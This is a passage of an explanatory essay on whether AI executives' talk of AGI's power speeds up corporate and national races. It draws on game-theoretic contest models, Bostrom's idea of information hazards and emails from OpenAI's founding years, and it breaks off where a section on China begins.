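# Whether executives' talk of AGI's world-changing power fuels corporate and national races

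## How talk about AGI could speed up a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies trying to build it, and their chief executives have described it as both a source of enormous wealth and power and a possible cause of human extinction. Critics argue that this talk, including sincere warnings, speeds up the race by making AGI look like a prize to investors, rival companies and governments. Others reply that products, profits and an existing rivalry between the United States and China drive the race, and that frank warnings can also make people hold back. Much of the disagreement is about what people would have done if the executives had kept quiet.

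### Terms

People disagree about what AGI means. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define it as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. An executive who uses the term for a less capable system can therefore leave a minister expecting one that meets this definition. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it might surpass humans by as much as humans surpass frogs or fieldmice, and that it could follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

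In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals and achieve "complete world domination". If AGI brings such a lead, coming second is worth almost nothing, which is why the case for hurrying relies so heavily on this idea.

A race is a contest in which each side speeds up, or takes less care, because it expects the other to do so. A company that hurries only because customers are waiting is not racing in this sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race needs a finishing line, which competition between countries over GDP lacks. Race framing is the habit of describing AI development as a contest that one company or country must win, and people can adopt it before a race has begun. In their 2025 paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed that the rhetoric had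 moved towards an AGI race but maintained that no such race was yet under way.

Talk about AGI's power includes two kinds of claim. A prize claim holds that AGI will bring its first owner exceptional wealth or power. Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is a clear example. A risk claim holds that AGI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. One example is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of 2023, quoted at the start of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), which placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement, which mentions no winner or rival. A listener could still infer AGI's power from the danger, since a system capable of ending humanity could presumably defeat an army. Critics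 of the warnings rely on that inference, but whether investors or officials make it is an empirical question.

The safer-hands argument holds that because AGI is dangerous, a careful developer or country should build it first, since a worse one otherwise will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author rejects this reasoning, summarizes it as "if we don't build it, then they will", and their building it would be worse. "They" can be another company or another country, and all the competitors can make this argument about each other at the same time. OpenAI's founders reasoned along these lines in 2015, and according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do.

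### Four links from a statement to a faster race

Talk about AGI has sped up a race only if four conditions hold: a statement reached an audience; it raised that audience's estimate of how valuable AGI would be, how soon it could arrive or how likely a rival was to get there first; the audience then spent more or took less care; and it would not have done so without the statement.

The audiences for this talk can affect a race in different ways. Investors supply the money for chips and data centres, and they can speed a company up even if they have no view about extinction. Rival companies can hire faster, release sooner or test less. Governments can subsidise their own firms, loosen rules and limit the chips a rival country can buy. But they can also regulate, and only they can force every company under their jurisdiction to slow down together.

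Researchers can most easily check whether a statement reached its audience. Investor letters, internal emails, hearing transcripts and official reports sometimes cite an executive by name. If a decision came before the statement, or relied entirely on other sources, that is evidence against the statement having influenced it.

It is harder to tell whether a speech has changed anyone's beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; sole control of it would give a decisive strategic advantage; national security and prosperity depend on who controls it; and somebody else is racing or soon will be. An executive's speech can persuade listeners of any of these. Good evidence would be that someone revised a private forecast, valuation or threat assessment after the speech and cited it as a reason. But listeners may already have held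 these beliefs, or may have discounted the speech. Investors, for example, know that people raising money have reasons to exaggerate.

There is some evidence that belief leads to action in governments. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran exercises that asked participants how Washington should respond to the arrival of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes, as the argument predicts. But people who favour aggressive policy may also be readier to believe in first-mover advantages, and advice in an exercise commits no money. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also write that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring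 advantage would drive an all-out race, but this is a premise of their strategy, and they did not measure it. For investors and companies, the useful evidence is spending, release dates and the time set aside for safety testing. If these do not change after the talk does, the link from belief to action does not hold for them.

The last link concerns what would have happened had nobody made the statement, which nobody can observe directly. It can help to compare firms that heard the claim with firms that did not, or spending that follows speeches with spending that follows sales. If investment rises with revenue and new products but stays flat after dramatic speeches, the talk did little. Any assessment also has to count the ways talk can slow a race. A warning that wins one company extra funding but also leads to a law that slows all of them may leave the race slower than if nobody had given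 it.

### Attention hazard

People worried that a warning could bring about the harm it describes before today's AI companies became well known. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The danger can come from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, or from a general idea without technical detail, which is called an idea hazard. An attention hazard arises when merely drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public.

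Bostrom argues that somebody who wants to do harm has countless possible methods and does not know which will work best. From a public debate about defending against viral attack, he can learn that the defenders, who have presumably thought about it, consider viruses more promising than conventional explosives. The better the defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to him. "Everyone knows this already" is therefore a poor defence of discussing an idea publicly, since repetition makes the idea more salient.

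Bostrom says that silence has its own dangers, because clumsy attempts to suppress a secret reveal that it is valuable. He also accepts that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he hopes that on balance such work reduces the risks.

Writers often cite the case of al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of the group's military committee, about biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, reproduces the text, which came from one of two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly voicing concern about how easy they were to make. The two men started a programme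 the following month.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) treat the episode as a warning that backfired. They compare it to an older case, in which Japan concluded from the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocol that Western powers thought such weapons useful.

The memo is unusually good evidence for the first two links, because the audience names the source of its belief. The evidence for the other links is weaker. The programme's first budget was between $2,000 and $4,000, and its first scientist never obtained a disease-causing strain of anthrax. Al-Qaeda might also have become interested in weapons of mass destruction without the warnings. Pita and Gunaratna note that George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced that interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. If Tenet was right,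 the attack prompted al-Qaeda's interest and the warnings added little.

The concept fits talk about AGI only in part. Bostrom confined his paper to true information, so an exaggerated claim about the prize falls outside his definition, although it could affect a listener in much the same way. AI companies already know that AGI is the goal, so the concept fits best where an audience had been ignoring the subject, such as a finance ministry, a general staff, or a wealthy founder in another industry. Bostrom also observed that merely demonstrating that something is possible can prompt others to work on it. A successful product does this too, so others may join the race because of the product rather than executives' speeches.

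### A contest with numbers

How much a belief about the prize should change behaviour depends on the contest. In the simplest useful model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each player's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for real companies.

Suppose two players compete for a stake S, with effort measured in the same units as the stake. If they spend x and y, the first player wins with probability x/(x + y) and has an expected net gain of S·x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of effort raises that player's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², which is 1/(4x) when both spend the same. Each player benefits from adding effort until the stake multiplied by this increase falls to one, the unit of effort added. At that point S/(4x) = 1, so each player spends a quarter of the stake.

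Each of the two players spends 25 when the prize is worth 100 and 50 when it is worth 200. Their spending depends on what they believe the prize is worth, so if a speech persuades both that a prize of 100 is worth 200, each spends 50. Each has an even chance of winning 100, so their spending equals their expected winnings and leaves them no expected gain.

Talk can also attract new players. With three players and a prize of 100, each spends 22.2, slightly less than before, but total spending rises from 50 to 66.7. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a much fuller model of competing laboratories and finds that adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard stays the same. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, individual labs may ease off, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

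Now add a disaster that costs everyone 1,000 and wipes out the prize. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) has a contest of the same shape, in which the winner collects only if nothing goes wrong and every player pays if something does. What drives effort is the gap between winning and losing:

stake = (1 − own risk) × prize + (rival's risk − own risk) × cost of disaster

Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% whoever wins, so the prize is worth 90. The winner and the loser each bear the same expected loss of 100 from disaster, so the difference between winning and losing is still 90, and effort falls only from 25 to 22.5. Effort would stay at 22.5 even if the disaster were twice as bad. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that a shared catastrophe, however large, does not deter players who are already racing.

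If each player instead puts its own risk of disaster at 5% and its rival's at 20%, as in the safer-hands argument, at least one of them is wrong, but both try harder to win. Each values winning at 245: 95 from the prize, plus 150 because the expected loss from disaster is 50 rather than 200. Each player's effort rises to about 61, well over twice its level when there was no disaster to fear. A larger disaster now raises effort further. If the loss were 2,000, each player's effort would be about 99.

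The table gives each player's own estimate of its expected result. "Race alone" means continuing with a token effort after the rival has stopped.

| Belief about disaster | Effort each | Both race | Quit alone | Race alone | Joint halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 25 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% whoever wins | 22.5 | −77.5 | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| 5% own, 20% rival's | 61.25 | −138.75 | −200 | 45 | 0 |

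In the equal 10% case, each player's payoff from racing is −77.5, which is half of 90, minus 100 for the expected disaster and 22.5 for the effort. Quitting alone gives −100, because the rival builds the system anyway, and a joint halt gives 0. A player who believes the warning can therefore race and call for a joint pause without contradicting itself. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis and Amodei took much this position in January 2026, when both favoured a pause on condition that everyone paused. So when an executive warns of extinction and keeps building, his behaviour doesn't show whether the warning is sincere or marketing, because a believer and a cynic could both act this way.

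The "race alone" column bears on a dispute among the modellers. At an equal 10% risk, a player whose rival has stopped would lose 10 by carrying on, so a halt would hold by itself once each could see the other stop. Tan reports that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, similarly found that cooperation becomes stable when the expected loss from misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers never intended) exceeds the advantage of moving first. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adding existential risk could also create conditions for cooperation, although the simplest game ends in mutual sabotage and adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Tan answers that these results apply to players who have yet to start. Once a race is on, Tan argues, the rival accelerates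 by default and waiting brings either defeat or shared ruin, which rules out the table's two right-hand columns.

The disagreement is about whether a rival might really stop, and talk can influence that belief as well as beliefs about the prize. With the safer-hands beliefs, carrying on alone is worth 45, so each player would break a halt that both prefer to racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other side does. At an equal 10%, the players face a coordination game instead. A speech that persuades a government that its rival is reckless can move that government from the second row of the table to the third without changing anyone's estimate of the prize.

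Fudenberg and Koh study what such coordination requires. In their model, two firms advance a technology that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, and at high risk each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they advance the technology to a definite limit and then stop. If they learn of a stop too slowly, they may keep racing until disaster. When each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Faster detection can even hurt for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

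The simple contest has no monitoring or trust. Its players also cannot invest in safety, and going faster does not make disaster more likely. The last two omissions are serious because trading care for speed has been central to this literature since a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In Gan's model, speed does add danger. Three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Competition for the prize accounts for much of the difference, but Gan set the strength of that competition so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. The result is therefore not evidence of how strongly real companies respond to a prize.

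The illustration also assumes that players judge their own chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that when players overrate the effect of their own effort, more of them always enter, but each may put in more or less effort depending on how overconfident they are and how many are competing. Hype about a company's own prospects therefore won't necessarily make that company try harder.

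The model includes neither investors nor customers. A company that earns money from its current systems has a reason to build better ones even without the prospect of AGI, but a model of a contest for a single final prize cannot account for that reason.

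## From DeepMind to OpenAI, 2010 to 2018

DeepMind and OpenAI both got early money and encouragement from people who thought superintelligence might destroy humanity. DeepMind's backers took AGI seriously when few other investors did. OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to DeepMind, which Google had already bought. The OpenAI case is unusually well documented because one of the founders later sued the others and their private emails became public.

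### DeepMind's first backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

Few investors wanted to hear about AGI in 2010, but Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, did. He gave money to the Singularity Institute, a small research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped to found. Yudkowsky had argued for years that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless its makers first worked out how to control it. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the institute's conference in 2010 and met Thiel, whose venture capital firm became one of DeepMind's first investors. Elon Musk invested later, after meeting Hassabis. In 2014 he told CNBC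 that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI and wasn't looking for a return.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale, so their worries shaped the deal. But Google also had practical reasons to buy. DeepMind had just shown a program that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, and Google already had a deep-learning group, Google Brain, and had bought a start-up from the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in 2013. Fear of superintelligence probably mattered more to DeepMind's first funding than to its sale.

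In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far from respectable, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing one of his fiercest critics, and he knew about DeepMind's funding only second-hand. But he helped decide to start OpenAI, so he is a direct witness on that point, although he was writing more than seven years later.

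### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* models competing teams that take less care in order to move faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated an early version in 2013 and published the paper in 2016.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI turns out safe, so a level of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

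A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader has a capability of 1.5 against the runner-up's 1.2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. If both took full precautions, a safety level of 1, the leader would win safely with a score of 0.5. But the runner-up could beat that score by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. The leader would then have to cut too, and the undercutting would continue until the runner-up's safety reached zero. The runner-up would then score 1.2, which the leader could match with a safety level of 0.3. The leader therefore can't keep its safety level above 0.3, the size of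 its lead, without risking defeat.

If enmity is 0.5, losing matters less to the runner-up. It stops undercutting the leader on safety sooner, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. Adding teams tends to raise the risk, since the gap between the top two is usually smaller in a larger field.

A team that doesn't know how its capability compares with its rivals' has less reason to take risks with safety. If nobody knows any capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and so does a team that knows a rival is close behind. The table gives the risk of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2, calculated from the model's equilibrium.

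| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, adding a third team can slightly reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can therefore take more safety precautions. The risk is greater when teams differ little in skill, because cutting safety then has more effect on who wins.

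Talk about AGI could change any of these quantities. It can persuade someone to start another team, make teams more hostile to one another, or reveal how far a team has got. But the model assumes that every team would take full precautions if it had no rivals, and would know how to, and neither assumption holds for a developer that doesn't believe in the danger.

Bostrom included a version of the model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which explained how extra teams could make AI more dangerous. That August Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman recommended it in a blog post in early 2015, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both men recommended the book in the months before they started a new team, OpenAI.

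### The founders' emails and the trial

Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" by giving a nonprofit a for-profit arm. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, contains emails from the court case and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. More came out at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and Field describes the exhibits one by one in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

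On 18 May 2026 the jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, as Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, and the judge adopted the finding. The verdict therefore did not settle whose account of the history was right. Musk said that nobody had ruled on the merits and that he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

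Both sides had much to gain from their version of events. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and wanted Altman removed. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that no document or other witness supported Musk. TechCentral's *Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy. The founders' writing from 2015 is therefore better evidence than their memories in 2026, although lawyers chose which emails to file and some passages remain blacked out.

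The two sides agreed, however, that Google's lead was central to OpenAI's founding. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance". OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk's real concern was beating Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). In *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, Gold and Delouya (2026) report Altman's testimony that he almost didn't start the company because Google was so far ahead. This agreement is fairly convincing because the two sides disagreed about nearly everything else.

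### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

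This safer-hands argument assumes that if nobody can stop AI from being built, building it yourself adds little harm. Altman offered no evidence for that assumption, and Musk did not ask for any in his reply.

By 24 June the plan was to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman proposed a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, to decide what counted as the good of the world. He had also been working on a letter calling for AI regulation, but now thought it best to get the laboratory going before releasing it. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

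At the 2026 trial, Musk gave a more personal explanation. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the court, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Page, a co-founder of Google, had predicted that AI would bring utopia. By Musk's account, Page used "specieist" to mean someone who favours humans over digital life.

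Musk dated the quarrel to 2015, but his biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013. The *New York Times* described an argument in front of more than 30 guests at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If that was the decisive quarrel, it came after Altman's email and after Musk had agreed to the plan, so it could have strengthened Musk's resolve but couldn't have given him the idea. An earlier quarrel could have done both. Altman's first email mentions Google but not Page.

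Musk's motives are clearer in his emails from that autumn. In November 2015 he suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Field reports that he was ready to take time from SpaceX and Tesla because, if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

Musk also shaped OpenAI's public announcement with the competition in mind. Brockman's draft mentioned $100 million in funding. Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead, "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He eventually gave about $38 million. The press release was mainly for researchers; Musk said its "whole point" was "to attract top talent".

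On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Brockman confirmed that OpenAI had raised founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and had asked staff to promise to ignore other offers.

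Even then OpenAI was paying less than some of its competitors. Brockman noted that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's package also included shares in Y Combinator, so the gap in total pay was smaller than the gap in salary. Still, appealing to its mission helped the new laboratory compete for researchers when it could not outbid Facebook. Staff are also an audience for talk about AGI, and a laboratory that recruits them for less can do more with the same money.

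### The objection to openness

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?". OpenAI had promised to spread AI as widely as possible, and Musk had argued that wide access was the best protection against misuse. Alexander imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. If Dr. Good is ahead, he can use his lead to make his AI safe, but if he publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral catches up and can skip the precautions.

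The argument is strongest in a hard takeoff, where AI improves very quickly once it reaches a certain level, because the first system to do so would leave no time to correct a mistake. If progress is gradual and AI is easy to control, wide access makes more sense, since many systems of similar strength can restrain one another. Brockman described this second scenario in a draft reply to *Wired* in March 2016, writing that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". Alexander complained that OpenAI was betting on this scenario.

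The founders read the essay. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded them an email from someone whose name is redacted, who cited the essay and told him that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He summarised the hard-takeoff argument fairly and largely accepted it. As AI got closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term because it helped recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup" to the email.

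Within three weeks of the launch, the founders privately agreed to eventually stop sharing their research. This addressed Alexander's worry about giving careless developers a shortcut, but not the danger described in *Racing to the Precipice*, that adding another team can make everyone less safe even if that team keeps all its work secret.

### Fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders soon decided they were losing to DeepMind. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote in February 2016, when he told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. By December he was telling colleagues at Neuralink, another of his companies, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because the "sense of urgency is not as high", according to Field. This was a real race, because Musk wanted to speed up in response to DeepMind.

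Computing power was the main problem. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training AI, and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. He thought that in as little as four years each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm might take another two to four years. OpenAI would need a lot of capital to have any influence over how AGI began.

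That summer the founders discussed a for-profit company. Brockman also sketched a later "government project", without giving a date, around the time Altman was himself approaching US officials. Sutskever and Brockman wanted to raise far more than $100 million because they thought a data centre alone would cost that much. Musk wanted control, at least at first. In September Brockman understood him to be insisting on 50% to 60% of the shares. TechCentral reports that Altman testified that Musk had once demanded 90%.

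On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Hassabis might create one, and they shared his fear, so they argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also had doubts about Altman and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

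OpenAI's founders initially agreed that Google was the wrong owner for AGI. Once success seemed possible, they applied the same reasoning to one another. Anyone who believes that the first owner of AGI might rule the world has a reason to distrust every possible owner, including allies.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would not fund OpenAI until the others committed to staying. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* maintains that everyone had agreed on a for-profit structure and that the talks ended because the others refused to give Musk full control. The emails support the point about control. But Brockman was also thinking about money. In *Musk vs. Altman*, Roytburg (2026) quotes his private notes from that month, in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Brockman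 may have wanted both to prevent a dictatorship and to become rich, and the notes don't show which mattered more to him.

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher whom Musk had since hired for Tesla, agreed. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and Karpathy guessed the figure might now be half a billion a year. He thought that OpenAI couldn't raise that much, and that publishing its research might be "making things worse" because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using car sales to pay for the research.

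Musk left OpenAI's board in February and turned to AI at Tesla, planning to bring three or four OpenAI staff with him. Field describes texts from that month in which Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, the "only nonnegotiable net good action" she could see. Musk doubted that he could do so in any meaningful way, which left competing with him. Tesla became the second competing effort, after OpenAI, that Musk backed out of fear of one powerful laboratory. In November he wrote to Gabe Newell of the games company Valve that Tesla had "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

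### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, after Altman sent Musk a draft and Musk replied, "Sounds fine". The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

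In the model, a promise to help a competitor win, which few companies have ever made, would reduce both the number of teams and their enmity when the danger is greatest. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough, whether it shared the right values, and how close it was to AGI. The strongest candidate in 2018 was DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders had spent three years describing as a potential dictatorship, so they were unlikely to consider it value-aligned.

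The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that safety and policy advocacy alone would not be enough. That commitment applied immediately, but OpenAI had promised to stop racing only if a suitable rival came close to building AGI. In March 2019, as OpenAI prepared to announce its for-profit arm and discussed a multi-billion-dollar investment, its draft statement repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received less or nothing.

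### What OpenAI's founding changed

In 2021, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for how badly OpenAI's launch had hurt humanity's chances of survival. In his view, Musk had destroyed "a nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI by turning the question into who would own the technology.

Yudkowsky's argument has some merit. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, Musk, Hassabis and other leading figures signed an open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial. By December, DeepMind and OpenAI were fighting over researchers. But the letter did not bind anyone to limit development or share control, and Google and Facebook were already competing for the same people. Yudkowsky can show that relations got worse, but he can only guess whether the earlier goodwill would have survived once AGI looked profitable.

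In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, Musk conceded that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He had lost his lawsuit two months earlier and runs a rival company, so he had reasons to present OpenAI as a mistake. But he was also criticising one of his own decisions, which makes the concession more believable.

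OpenAI's defenders can point out that Google's AI research was large and did not depend on OpenAI. By Karpathy's figure, Musk's entire donation of $38 million would have covered less than two months of DeepMind's 2016 spending. In early 2018 Karpathy also sent Musk figures showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017.

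Their other defence concerns power. In April 2016 Musk explained in a draft reply to a *New York Times* journalist that he had helped create OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. With only one laboratory, development might have been slower and more careful, but Google's owners would have controlled the resulting AI. *Racing to the Precipice* can't properly assess this concern because it considers only whether the AI is safe and how much each team dislikes losing. And if Page was as relaxed about the danger as Musk claims, Google might not have used a comfortable lead to be careful, so competition would have reduced safety less. This argument depends heavily on Musk's account of a private conversation, and Hassabis and Legg, who ran the laboratory, did take the danger seriously.

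The documents leave little doubt that warnings about superintelligence reached OpenAI's founders, but are less clear about what changed the founders' minds. Altman credits Yudkowsky, Musk credits the quarrel with Page, and both had read Bostrom. Except for the 2014 and 2015 recommendations of Bostrom's book, these accounts all date from long afterwards. Some readers of the emails on LessWrong suspect that Musk would have found a reason to build AGI himself no matter who was in the lead. One of them argued that ambitious people tend to think they can do the most important job better than whoever is doing it, and that Musk could have replaced the complaint about Page with another.

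The evidence that belief led to action is much stronger. Musk gave money and time because he thought AI might be an existential threat, as he explained in an email a few weeks before the launch. He and Altman raised salaries in response to DeepMind, and the founders sought far more capital because they feared falling behind. This is evidence of more speed and spending, but the emails don't show OpenAI skimping on safety in these years. Its founders planned to require the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. When its safety team objected in January 2018 to raising money by selling a cryptocurrency, Altman took the concerns to Musk and the whole staff, and the founders soon dropped the idea.

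OpenAI probably would not have existed without these beliefs. Altman told Musk in a February 2023 text message, which Roytburg quotes, that he didn't think it "would have happened without you". It is much harder to show that these beliefs had sped up AI development as a whole by the end of 2018. The emails contain no sign that Google changed its plans because of OpenAI, apart from DeepMind's reported counteroffers. In December 2018, Musk thought that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed "billions per year immediately".

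The talk that moved the founders also differed from the speeches that critics now complain about. It came from a philosopher's book, Yudkowsky's warnings and an argument between friends, and nobody was using it to sell shares. OpenAI's launch announcement, with its $1 billion figure, came closest to a sales pitch, and Musk most wanted it to impress the researchers whom Google and Facebook were trying to hire.

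## The first claims of a national AI race, 2017 to 2022

Officials in Washington had begun to worry about China while OpenAI's founders were worried about Google. From 2017, technology executives, defence contractors and an official commission told the US government that it was in a contest with China over AI. Nearly all of them meant AI in general, including facial recognition and battlefield software. The exception was Sam Altman, who reportedly warned intelligence officials in private about a Chinese project to build AGI.

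### China's plan as Washington read it

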